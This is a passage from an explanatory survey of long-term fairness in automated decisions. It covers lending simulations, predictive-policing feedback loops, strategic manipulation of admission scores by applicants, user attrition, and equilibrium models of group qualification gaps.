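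The effect can even make a favoured group look disadvantaged. If the bank had accepted 55% of group B's qualified applicants in the first year and 95% in the second, group B would have had the higher rate in both years but the lower rate overall, 0.62 against 0.70.

Lending itself can produce these conditions. Defaults lower group B's scores, so fewer of its members would repay a later loan. Meanwhile, the scores of group A's borrowers may rise, so that a larger share of its good borrowers clears the cut-off. This raises the TPR that the bank has to match in group B, while group B has fewer qualified applicants left to benefit. The replication by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues fits this account. Over the whole run, their EO agent had a TPR of 0.83 in the advantaged group and 0.73 in the disadvantaged group, which is still far more equal than the profit-maximiser's 0.92 and 0.32.

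Whether the yearly or overall rates matter depends on the complaint. The yearly rates are evidence against a complaint of unequal treatment at the time of application, because a qualified resident who applies in year two has the same chance of approval in either group. Overall, though, the bank refused 43% of group B's qualified applications and 30% of group A's. The bank's responsibility for that difference depends on why group B's qualified applicants became scarce, which the TPRs don't show. The bank is partly responsible if the cause was loans that it should never have made, but it is hard to blame if the cause was a local factory closing.

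A bank that wanted equal overall rates would also have to act early. In year one it accepts 50 of group B's 100 qualified applicants. Even if it accepts all 20 in year two, group B's overall rate reaches only 0.58, and the bank can equalize the rates only by refusing about a third of group A's qualified applicants. To bring both groups to 0.70, it would have needed to accept 66 of group B's qualified applicants in year one, so it would have had to predict how few would qualify in year two.

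### Banks that plan ahead

Neither of the agents that D'Amour and colleagues compared can plan ahead. Their results show what happens when a bank repeatedly applies a one-round rule, but not how a bank would lend if it considered the later effects of its loans. Like the patient bank in the town example, such a bank would have a reason to lend more, but also a reason to avoid the worst loans, because a default hurts future business.

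Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues included several agents that learn to maximise reward over the whole run. The simplest uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no fairness requirement. A second adds the method of Yu and colleagues, which penalises actions during training when the gap between the groups' TPRs is too large or fails to shrink. A third, the replication's own method, learns a correction to the bank's reward that makes the two groups look more alike to the algorithm. These are the results for the version in which repayment depends only on the score:

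| Agent | Looks ahead | Total reward | Final credit gap | TPR, advantaged group | TPR, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximiser | No | 3,671 | 3.08 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| EO agent | No | 3,794 | 2.71 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,869 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| PPO with a penalty for unequal TPRs | Yes | 3,366 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| PPO with a corrected reward | Yes | 3,568 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

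The bank earned about 5% more by planning ahead without a fairness requirement than by maximising immediate profit, but this did little for the disadvantaged group. The group's true positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the credit gap hardly changed. In this simulation, the incentive to invest in future customers was evidently too weak to close the gap.

The agents that combined planning with a fairness requirement left the smallest gaps but earned less reward. The perfect TPRs in the last row call for a little caution, because a bank that lends to everybody also has a TPR of 1.00 in both groups. TPR doesn't count loans to people who default.

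The EO agent earned at least as much as the myopic profit-maximiser, despite its additional constraint. A constraint cannot raise the highest profit available, but the myopic bank does not reach that maximum over the long run. It refuses some borrowers whose improved scores would have made money later, and the fairness rule happens to lead the bank to approve some of them. The EO agent's advantage was clearer in the version with the hidden trait, where it earned 1,972 against 1,840.

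Yu and colleagues found something similar in their runs, where all but one of the fairness-constrained agents made more profit than the unconstrained ones. But one of the unconstrained agents was a PPO agent trained for long-run reward. It could have used any policy that the constrained agents used, so its lower profit means that training had not found the best policy.

The ranking of the learned agents also differs between studies. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, their penalised agent earned more than the EO agent despite having no oracle access, but the EO agent had more equal TPRs. In the replication, the penalised agent earned less on average and had a slightly smaller TPR gap. This difference in earnings may be due to chance, because the penalised agent's reward varied widely between training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±433 around the average.

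The form of the fairness requirement also matters. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a bank-loan simulation in which adding a traditional fairness constraint to a long-term objective did not necessarily produce long-term fairness, and pursuing long-term fairness did not guarantee equality of opportunity in the short term. To achieve both, the study's method also reverses a decision when the opposite one would be fairer and the agent has low confidence in its choice.

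### A bank with perfect information and no rivals

D'Amour and colleagues left demographic parity out of their comparison, the criterion that caused the most harm in the one-step experiments on FICO scores. They also simplified what the bank knows and how applicants behave.

Oracle access is probably the most generous of these. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with scores from 1 to 10, in which the bank sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Existing fairness-aware learning algorithms behaved much like plain PPO and failed to correct unfairness in the population as a whole. A real bank that tried to follow the EO rule would face this difficulty in addition to those D'Amour and colleagues found.

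The simulated applicants also keep applying no matter how often the bank refuses them. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, instead let people opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. In *Simulating Eutopia*, too, a group's application rate responds to the decisions it has observed. Letting applicants respond in this way could change how the EO agent is judged, because its additional loans might keep qualified members of the disadvantaged group applying when a stricter bank would have led them to stop. It could also make the TPR misleading, because the TPR counts only people who apply. A bank that discourages most of a group's good borrowers from applying can still have a high TPR among the few who remain.

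Finally, the simulated town has only one lender. *MAFE* (2025) observes that models of fairness in sequential decisions generally assume a single decision-maker. With several banks, an applicant refused by one could raise their score by repaying another, and a default at one bank would affect decisions at all of them. A bank that lent to a low scorer might bear the risk of the first loan and then lose the customer to a competitor once their score improved, so even a far-sighted bank would have less reason to lend.

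## What happens when decisions determine the data, or people adapt to the rule?

In the lending simulations, the bank's decisions changed people's credit scores. Feedback can also arise in other ways. Police officers find crime only where they patrol, applicants prepare for whatever test a college sets, and people stop using a service that treats them badly.

### Patrols that follow their own records

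Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and one officer. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in North and a black ball for every one in South. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds an incident there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

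Let $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_S$ be the chances of finding an incident on a visit to each district, and let $x$ be North's share of the balls. The officer goes north with probability $x$, so a day adds a North ball with probability $x\lambda_N$ and a South ball with probability $(1-x)\lambda_S$. The chance that the next new ball is a North ball is therefore

$$\frac{x\lambda_N}{x\lambda_N + (1-x)\lambda_S}.$$

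If the two districts have the same crime rate, this fraction equals $x$, so the new records tend to repeat the old split. Ensign and colleagues show that the split then settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the crime rates are equal.

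If the rates differ, the district with the higher rate gets a larger share of new balls than it has of old ones, so its share tends to keep growing. In the limit, it receives every patrol. This happens even with rates of 10% in North and 11% in South, even though allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to South.

Convergence to this limit can be very slow, however. If we ignore chance, North's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of South's. If each area starts with one ball, South would need about 31 billion recorded incidents before it had nine times as many as North. When crime rates are this close, the split in any real city would depend mainly on the initial records and early luck.

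A larger difference in crime rates takes effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug-use incidents as the true crime rates. These were 3.69 in the region with the most recorded incidents and 2.82 in the region with the second most. The urn started with a ball for each incident in the historical records, 609 for the first region and 379 for the second. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. Allocating patrols in proportion to the true crime rates would send 56.7% of them to the first region. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all patrols there.

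Incidents that residents report reduce the problem, because police learn of them whether or not an officer is nearby. When reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops* gives the first Oakland region about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct figure. But the calculation assumes that residents of every area report crime at the true rate, and the paper cites considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

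### Correcting for where the officer went

Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in North and 100 in South, and the crime rates are again 10% and 11%. The officer finds 90 incidents in North and 11 in South, so North looks about eight times as bad.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by keeping each discovered incident only with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In this example, the police keep 10% of North's 90 incidents, which is 9, and 90% of South's 11, which is 9.9. The ratio is now 10 to 11, as it should be. In symbols, the chances of adding a North ball and a South ball become

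$$x\lambda_N(1-x) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-x)\lambda_S\,x,$$

and the factor $x(1-x)$ cancels when we compare them. New records therefore arrive in the right proportion whatever the current split, and the urn converges to 48% of patrols for North and 52% for South.

The correction discards about 82 of the 101 incidents. The police could instead keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to the patrol rate in its district, a standard method for surveys that sample some people more often than others. Either way, the officer has to visit every district sometimes, because neither method can correct for a district with no records.

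Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering the incidents it trained on. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The predicted split between regions varied widely from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct split, with some noise, when the filter was used. The test assumed that officers on patrol discover crime at its true rate. If officers recorded minor offences in one district and ignored them in another, the correction would preserve that bias.

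### Finding the same share of incidents everywhere

One possible goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2019) instead requires that someone who commits a crime have the same chance of arrest in every district.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose a busy district averages three incidents a day and a quiet one averages one. The daily numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and each officer can deal with one incident a day. Allocating four officers in proportion to crime puts three in the busy district and one in the quiet one. They find about 78% of incidents in the busy district but only 63% in the quiet one, because three officers can share an uneven workload, while a lone officer has nothing to do on some days and too much on others.

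An allocator that aims for equal chances also has to learn how much crime goes undetected. If three officers find three incidents, they cannot tell whether three or ten occurred. Elzayn and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns from arrests made by the officers it previously deployed, proved that it overcomes the resulting feedback loop, and tested it on crime data from Philadelphia.

The attention simulation by D'Amour and colleagues builds on both of these studies. At each step, an agent divides its units of attention among several sites. Site $k$ has $y_{k,t}$ incidents, drawn from a Poisson distribution with rate $R_{k,t}$, and an agent that sends $a_{k,t}$ units there discovers $\hat y_{k,t} = \min(a_{k,t}, y_{k,t})$ of them. As *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) notes, D'Amour and colleagues measured unfairness by the largest difference between any two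 sites in the probability of discovery. Yu and colleagues, who reused the simulation, estimate it from all the incidents so far:

$$\Delta_t = \max_{k,k'} \left| \frac{\sum_t \hat y_{k,t}}{\sum_t y_{k,t}+1} - \frac{\sum_t \hat y_{k',t}}{\sum_t y_{k',t}+1} \right|.$$

One of the agents is purely greedy. It estimates each site's incident rate and assigns its units one at a time, each to the site where it is most likely to find an incident. According to Yu and colleagues, this agent discovered the most incidents of the agents that D'Amour and colleagues tested and was also the fairest.

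A greedy agent can be fair when neglected sites eventually draw its attention, provided its estimates keep up with the changing incident rates. In the version of the model that Yu and colleagues describe, the rate at a site rises by a fixed amount $d$ when the agent ignores it and falls by $d$ for every unit of attention it receives. A neglected site therefore gets worse until it becomes the most attractive place to send the next unit. In the urn model, by contrast, a neglected district produces no records and stays neglected.

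This good result is fragile. With six units and five sites, Yu and colleagues found that the greedy agent concentrated its units on one site after another, so the incident rates oscillated, and agents trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward. With ten sites, incident rates under the greedy agent rose out of control. The update rule may explain this. If all six units go to one site, its rate falls by $6d$ while the rate at each other site rises by $d$. The total therefore falls by $2d$ with five sites but rises by $3d$ with ten. Spreading the six units over six of the ten sites would reduce the total by $2d$.

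Even while it was failing, the greedy agent had a smaller fairness gap than an agent whose reward included a penalty for unfairness. A small gap means only that the agent finds similar shares of incidents everywhere, and those shares may all be low.

The response to neglect can also differ between sites. In a harder version of the simulation in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, the sites that start with the most incidents respond more slowly to both attention and neglect. An agent can then ignore these sites without losing much reward, so the incentive that made the greedy agent fair is weakest at the sites that most need attention.

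### Applicants who raise their scores

People also respond to a rule they know about. A college that admits by test score gives applicants a reason to raise their scores, and some can do this more easily than others. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan object to earlier models that assume everyone can adapt equally well.

An invented example shows how unequal preparation costs matter. A college wants to admit everyone whose honest score, the one they would get without special preparation, is at least 70. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A place is worth 100 to every applicant. Each extra point costs an applicant 5 in group A and 10 in group B, whose members have less money and free time. An applicant from A will therefore add up to 20 points to get in, and one from B up to 10.

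| Published cut-off | Lowest honest score admitted, A | Lowest honest score admitted, B | Wrong decisions | Average cost of admission for the qualified, A | Average cost of admission for the qualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 30 unqualified people admitted | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 10 unqualified people admitted from A | 8 | 17 |
| 90 | 70 | 80 | 10 qualified people refused from B | 33 | 67 |

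A college that anticipates the manipulation will choose a cut-off between 80 and 90. Every cut-off in this range leads to ten mistakes, but the choice determines which applicants are misjudged. Between the two extremes, the college admits some unqualified members of A and refuses some qualified members of B. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern arises in their model whenever one group faces higher costs. Separate cut-offs of 90 for A and 80 for B would remove the mistakes but would require the college to treat the groups differently.

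The last two columns show the "social burden", which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they choose to bear it. The paper shows that when an institution raises its cut-off to become more accurate, this burden also rises, and the disadvantaged group can bear more of it. In the example, the difference between the groups grows from 0 at a cut-off of 70 to 33 at a cut-off of 90.

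Hu and colleagues found cases where subsidizing group B's costs leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the college has set its cut-off at 80 and now pays half of B's costs. Both groups can then afford up to 20 points, so the college can admit exactly the qualified people from each by raising the cut-off to 90. No more members of B get in, and the average cost for B's qualified applicants rises from 17 to 33 even with the subsidy. In group A, ten people lose their places and the qualified applicants pay more. Only the college gains, if better selection is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

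D'Amour and colleagues extended these models to repeated admissions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, describes the applicants as students who can change their features at different costs, for instance by taking preparation courses. D'Amour and colleagues found that a college that knows these costs can learn a rule almost as accurate as the best rule for unaltered scores.

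They also warn that even institutions that have not adopted rules built to resist manipulation should consider the fairness effects of such rules. One possible reason is that ordinary retraining can produce similar effects. Suppose the college in the example starts with a cut-off of 70 and adjusts it each year to fit the previous year's results. Everyone who buys points stops at exactly 70, so most of the people with that score are unqualified. The college raises the cut-off slightly, and applicants buy enough points to reach the new one. The cut-off stops rising at 77.5, where half of the people with that score are qualified. A member of B with an honest score of 70 must now pay 75 to get in, and a member of A must pay 37.5, although the college never planned for manipulation.

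The simulation also tests the effect of noise, which makes even an honest score an imperfect sign of who is qualified. Noise limits how accurate any rule can be, and in a model like this one it adds to the burden on group B. Suppose a qualified applicant scores 65 on a bad day and the cut-off is 80. Making up the difference costs a member of A 75, but it costs a member of B 150, which is more than the place is worth, so an applicant from B gives up.

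These costs are less serious if preparation teaches students something. In the models, preparation only raises scores. If a course also makes students better at their later studies, some of the money is an investment, and the rise in scores is partly a real improvement. But group B would still pay twice as much for preparation.

### People who leave

A service that retrains its model on its current users can unintentionally lose a minority group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models users who are more likely to leave when the system makes larger errors for them, and a company that retrains on those who remain.

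Take a service that predicts what people will type and has a single setting between 0 and 1. Group A writes in a way that suits 0, and group B in a way that suits 1. A user's error is the squared distance from the setting that suits them, and it is also their probability of leaving before the next round. The setting with the lowest average error is then equal to B's share of the users. With 70 users from A and 30 from B, and no new ones arriving, the service develops as follows:

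| Round | Users from A | Users from B | Setting | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 64 | 15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 61 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 61 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The average error falls in every round because the people with the largest errors have left. A company that tracks only this average would think its service was getting better for everyone.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst case instead of the average. It minimises the highest average error that any reweighting of the users, within set limits, can produce. This can protect any group above a chosen size without data on who belongs to it. In the example, the method would give a setting of 0.5, everyone would have an error of 0.25, and group B would keep its 30% share.

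After three rounds of departures, this method would leave the service with 42 users in total, compared with 62 under ordinary training. The example exaggerates the loss because it allows no newcomers, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues' model does. When they tested the method on a real text-completion task, it improved satisfaction among minority users.

### Leaving after an unjust refusal

In the lending simulation by Dankloff and colleagues, applicants who would repay leave after two refusals in a row. Each applicant also has ten neighbours in a social network, eight of them from the same group. A refused applicant leaves if the bank has refused a larger share of the neighbours from their own group than of those from the other group. Applicants whom the bank correctly refuses also drop out, so participation falls quickly under every rule.

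The researchers trained the bank's model on 4,000 artificial applicants and tested it on 1,000 over five steps. Besides demographic parity and equality of opportunity, they tried long-term counterfactual fairness, which requires an applicant's chance of approval at a chosen future step to be the same as it would be if they belonged to the other group. In the table, the gap is the difference between the groups' retention rates, in percentage points. The last column measures how far the groups' outcomes have diverged over time, where 0 is perfectly fair.

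| Bank's rule | Accuracy, step 5 | Still applying, step 5 | Gap, step 2 | Gap, step 5 | Long-term unfairness, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 73.4% | 15.0% | 26.6 | 14.0 | 0.244 |
| Equality of opportunity | 69.0% | 22.4% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 68.5% | 18.0% | 9.4 | 2.8 | 0.610 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 68.3% | 24.2% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.053 |

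Without a constraint, the disadvantaged group left much faster. The groups started at about the same size, so the figures imply that roughly 8% of the disadvantaged group and 22% of the other group were still applying at step 5. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in the population, the unconstrained bank's long-term unfairness was higher. The bank had therefore looked fairer partly because the people it treated worst had left, and departures lowered the average error in the typing example in the same way.

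Compared with no constraint, both standard criteria kept more people applying and narrowed the retention gap, but they ended with more long-term unfairness. Demographic parity also reversed the gap, so members of the advantaged group left faster. A bank's choice between these criteria and no constraint would therefore depend on whether it judged its rule by retention or by long-term unfairness.

Counterfactual fairness did best on both measures, but its constraint and the unfairness measure come from the same earlier work, so the bank had trained for something close to what the researchers then measured. The simulation also adds five times as much to one group's features as to the other's at every step, whatever the bank decides, so the lending rules did not cause all of the divergence. Some of the differences involve few people. At step 5, the retention gaps for equality of opportunity and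 counterfactual fairness differ by two percentage points, or about ten applicants in a group of 500. The researchers call the results preliminary.

### Why a remedy for one loop can fail in another

Reweighting the records corrects for unequal data collection. It works for patrols because the officer still visits both districts sometimes and the crime rates stay fixed. It cannot correct for applicants who have left, since they produce no new records to reweight. It would not help the college either, because the scores no longer mean what they did. When attention lowers the incident rate, as in the attention simulation, reweighting old records does not recover the current rate.

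Raising the cut-off counters manipulation, but it can drive people away. At a cut-off of 90, the college refuses qualified members of B with honest scores in the 70s. If they behaved like the applicants in the lending simulation, they would stop applying after two refusals. The college would then have even less evidence about the group it judges least accurately.

Training for the worst case is meant to keep people from leaving, and it depends on errors that the institution can see. A police force doesn't see the crime it misses in districts it never patrols, so the method can't give those errors more weight. Manipulation causes a different problem, because the college's largest errors may be on unqualified applicants who bought their way in, and a method that concentrates on large errors could then fit the rule to them.

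Equal acceptance rates or true positive rates can also reduce departures, as they did in the lending simulation, because fewer members of one group see the bank refusing people like them. But neither criterion makes test points cheaper. If the college met demographic parity by accepting the same share of each group, members of B who had to buy points would still pay twice as much for each one.

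## Do gaps between groups close, persist or grow in the long run?

Equilibrium analysis can show whether gaps close, persist or grow across a whole family of models, while a simulation shows where two groups end up under one set of assumptions. The researcher writes a group's qualification rate (the share of its members who are qualified) in the next round as a function of the current rate and the policy, then looks for rates that stay the same from one round to the next.

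### Fixed points and stability

Suppose that in each round a share $a$ of a group's unqualified members become qualified, and a share $b$ of its qualified members cease to be. If $z_t$ is the qualification rate in round $t$, then

$$z_{t+1} = a\,(1 - z_t) + (1-b)\,z_t.$$

The rate stops changing when as many people become qualified as stop being qualified, so $a(1-z) = bz$. This gives the **fixed point** $z^* = a/(a+b)$.

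Let $b$ be 0.1 in both groups, and let $a$ be 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The qualification rate settles at 0.67 in group A and 0.50 in group B. If a fair rule raises group B's $a$ to 0.15, its rate becomes 0.60 and the gap narrows from 17 points to 7. If the rule instead weakens the incentive to qualify and group B's $a$ falls to 0.05, its rate drops to 0.33 and the original gap doubles.

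The starting rates do not affect the long-run gap here, because the distance to the fixed point shrinks by the factor $1-a-b$ in every round. A gap therefore lasts only if the groups continue to differ in $a$ or $b$. For example, two groups with $a = b = 0.1$ that started 40 percentage points apart would be about 4 points apart after ten rounds.

This is no longer true if $a$ and $b$ depend on the current rate, as they do when a bank adjusts its cut-off to the applicants it sees. The update is then a curve, $z_{t+1} = F(z_t)$, which can have several fixed points. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out, which happens when the slope of $F$ there is between −1 and 1. A slope above 1 makes the point a tipping point, and groups on either side move away from it. If the slope is below −1, the rate overshoots the fixed point and may keep oscillating.

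Lear and Zhang note that measures of long-term fairness typically compare the groups' qualifications at equilibrium. This comparison leaves out how long the groups take to reach equilibrium. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, give the example of American bachelor's degrees. In 1967, 13% of men and 8% of women aged 25 or over had one. By 2015, nearly half a century later, the gap had closed, with 32% of men and 33% of women holding a degree.

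### When acceptance helps and when it discourages

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) makes $a$ and $b$ depend on the decisions people receive. Its model is a partially observed MDP. The decision-maker cannot see whether an applicant is qualified, only a feature such as a credit score, which tends to be higher for qualified people. In each round, the decision-maker sets the cut-offs that maximise immediate profit, with or without a fairness constraint.

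Let $T_{yd}$ be the chance that a person is qualified in the next round. Here $y$ is 1 if the person is qualified now and 0 if not, and $d$ is 1 after an acceptance and 0 after a refusal. If the cut-off lets in a share $f$ of a group's unqualified members, then

$$a = (1-f)\,T_{00} + f\,T_{01}, \qquad b = 1 - (1-\mathrm{TPR})\,T_{10} - \mathrm{TPR}\;T_{11}.$$

These chances can differ between groups. A fairness constraint also links the groups' cut-offs, so a change in one group's qualification rate affects the other group's prospects.

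Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the cut-offs vary continuously with the qualification rates. The equilibrium is unique if the ratio $b/a$ varies little enough with those rates, as it does when acceptance and refusal have similar effects on people's later qualifications.

A unique equilibrium can still be unstable. The researchers also ran the model on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, with incarceration as the decision. In the settings where incarceration made reoffending less likely, the reoffending rate oscillated 29% of the time. A plausible reason is that high reoffending leads to more incarceration, which lowers reoffending, and incarceration then falls too.

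The effect of a fairness constraint depends mainly on how people respond to being accepted. Acceptance may give them resources or encouragement (which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect), but it may also give them less reason to make an effort (the "lack of motivation" effect).

Suppose a fair rule raises the acceptance rate for group B's unqualified members from 20% to 70%, while $b$ stays at 0.1. The following invented probabilities reproduce the three outcomes of the opening example.

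| Situation in group B | $T_{00}$ (refused) | $T_{01}$ (accepted) | $a$ | Equilibrium rate | Gap to group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, either case | 0.08 or 0.12 | 0.18 or 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Fair rule, leg-up | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Fair rule, lack of motivation | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general result for groups whose features have the same distribution at each level of qualification but whose transition probabilities differ. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity never widen the equilibrium gap if the leg-up effect dominates for both qualified and unqualified people, and never narrow it if lack of motivation dominates for both. The disadvantaged group stays behind in either case.

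The features may also differ between groups. For example, a test might give unqualified members of group B lower scores than equally unqualified members of group A. Equality of opportunity still narrows the gap when the groups have the same transition chances, the leg-up effect dominates, and a good decision is valuable enough relative to a bad one. Under the same conditions, demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it, leaving group A behind. If the groups would have reached the same rate without a constraint, either criterion makes their rates differ whenever the features differ.

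The researchers also simulated loan repayment from FICO data, using assumed transition probabilities in which the leg-up effect dominated. Demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equality of opportunity did. The one-step experiment by Liu and colleagues ranked the two the other way, but this simulation assumes that acceptance improves everyone's chances of repaying, even those of likely defaulters.

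Lenders can also change the transition chances, for instance by training borrowers or supporting refused applicants. In this model, raising any $T_{yd}$ raises the group's equilibrium rate. Separate cut-offs can also bring the groups to the same rate, but only if the ranges of rates the groups can reach overlap.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents an older economic model of where the lack of motivation might come from. Workers first choose whether to invest in becoming qualified. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and decide whom to promote. The two groups have the same abilities and the same investment costs.

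In one of their examples, a promotion is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Qualified workers pass the test with probability 0.7 and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified workers fail with probability 0.8 and otherwise get an unclear result. Promoting a qualified worker earns the employer 2, and promoting an unqualified one costs 3.

With these stakes, employers promote workers with unclear results only if they believe that at least half of the group is qualified. Suppose they believe this of group A. Qualifying then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 0.2 to 1, which is worth $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, so 56% of group A qualify. If employers believe that less than half of group B is qualified, they promote only those who pass. Qualifying is then worth $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, so 49% of group B qualify. Employers are right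 about both groups, but the groups differ only because employers expected them to.

If the government requires equal promotion rates and group B is 5% of the workforce, the cheapest way for an employer to comply is to leave group A's standard unchanged and promote about a fifth of the group B workers who fail the test. Group B workers then have less to gain from qualifying, so fewer of them qualify.

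| | Group A | Group B before the mandate | Group B under the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Promoted | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing equilibrium". A rate of 56% in both groups is also a fixed point under the mandate, but it is unstable. If employers' estimate for group B falls to 55%, slightly less than 55% of the group will qualify next time, and the rate will gradually fall to 44%.

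The mandate can also succeed. Workers have no reason to qualify if employers promote everybody or nobody, so the incentive is strongest somewhere in between. Relaxing a very strict standard therefore encourages workers to qualify, while relaxing a lenient one discourages them. As a rough rule, Coate and Loury expect equal promotion rates to remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if qualifying is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. They consider it more reliable to reward workers directly for advancing, since this doesn't require employers to lower the standard.

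Laboratory evidence is more favourable to intervention than the example above. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) reports an experiment that induced discrimination between groups of participants and then subsidized firms for hiring from the disadvantaged group. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination, with little difference between the versions tested. But a hiring subsidy creates different incentives from a mandate for equal rates, so the experiment doesn't rule out the patronizing equilibrium.

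### Equality at whose level?

Mouzannar and colleagues model an institution that can see who is qualified and, without a fairness constraint, accepts exactly those people. A group's later qualifications depend on how many of its qualified and unqualified members the institution accepts, and this relationship is the same for both groups.

The institution can meet demographic parity either by refusing some qualified members of group A or by accepting some unqualified members of group B. With a gain of 1 on a good decision and a loss of 4 on a bad one, it accepts unqualified members of group B when group A makes up more than 80% of the population. This is the small-group effect from the one-step lending model.

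The two options have very different consequences if the groups would otherwise settle at different qualification rates. When the institution turns away qualified members of group A, it treats group B exactly as it would without the constraint. Group B therefore settles at the same rate as it would have anyway, and group A's rate comes down to match. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that, except from unusual starting points, this form of parity leads to equal rates if qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. The shared rate is never higher than group A's would have been without the constraint, and may be lower.

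When the institution accepts unqualified members of group B, group A is unaffected and group B may rise to group A's level. This outcome is better for everyone, including the institution in the long run. But the gap can persist if acceptance without qualifications weakens group B's incentive to become qualified.

Mouzannar and colleagues also look at groups that would become equal without any constraint. In this case, refusing qualified applicants does not benefit the institution and may leave it worse off. Accepting unqualified applicants can destroy the equality, but if doing so makes the groups converge fast enough, the institution earns more in total than it would without the constraint.

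### Gaps that persist under equal treatment

A gap can last even if the decision-maker ignores group membership and people in both groups respond in the same way. In the model of Raab and Liu, in *Unintended Selection* (2021), people copy strategies that seem to work for others in their own community. If $W_1$ is the average success of qualified people and $W_0$ that of unqualified people, a group's qualification rate changes according to

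$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t W_1}{z_t W_1 + (1-z_t) W_0}.$$

A group's odds are its qualified share divided by its unqualified share, and this rule multiplies them by $W_1/W_0$ in every round. Both groups face the same cut-off, so the multiplier is the same for both and the ratio between their odds never changes. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, start with 80% and 50% of their members qualified, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. If the process settles where half of the whole population is qualified, the shares end at 67% and 33%. Group A's odds are still four times group B's, but the gap between the shares has grown from 30 to 33 percentage points.

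The shared cut-off satisfies equalized odds, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and that unqualified people do too. This is a stricter criterion than equality of opportunity. Raab and Liu therefore conclude that equalized odds does not imply long-run fairness. A small temporary subsidy for everyone doesn't help much either, because the groups return to their old rates once it ends.

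Raab and Liu compared four policies in simulation. The shared cut-off preserved the gap, and demographic parity led to a patronizing equilibrium. The gap closed when the bank chose the most profitable cut-off for each group separately. It also closed under a feedback policy that adjusted each group's cut-off slightly in proportion to the gap.

At the stable equilibrium in this model, a stricter cut-off makes qualifying more worthwhile. The feedback policy therefore has to be stricter with the group that is behind, which would be hard to defend to that group. Raab and Liu point out that the bank could lower both cut-offs at the same time, so that it still accepts everyone the shared rule would have accepted.

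The result depends on the assumption that groups never learn from each other. Raab and Liu consider this their weakest assumption and conjecture that even a little exchange between groups would eventually close the gap.

Several stable equilibria can also keep groups apart. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, model a university that values both talent and wealth but sees only a test score that mixes them. Talent has the same distribution in every group. A group's average wealth in the next generation, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of its members whom the university admits now:

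$$\mu_{t+1} = 1 - \Phi\big(K\,(\tau - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t)\big).$$

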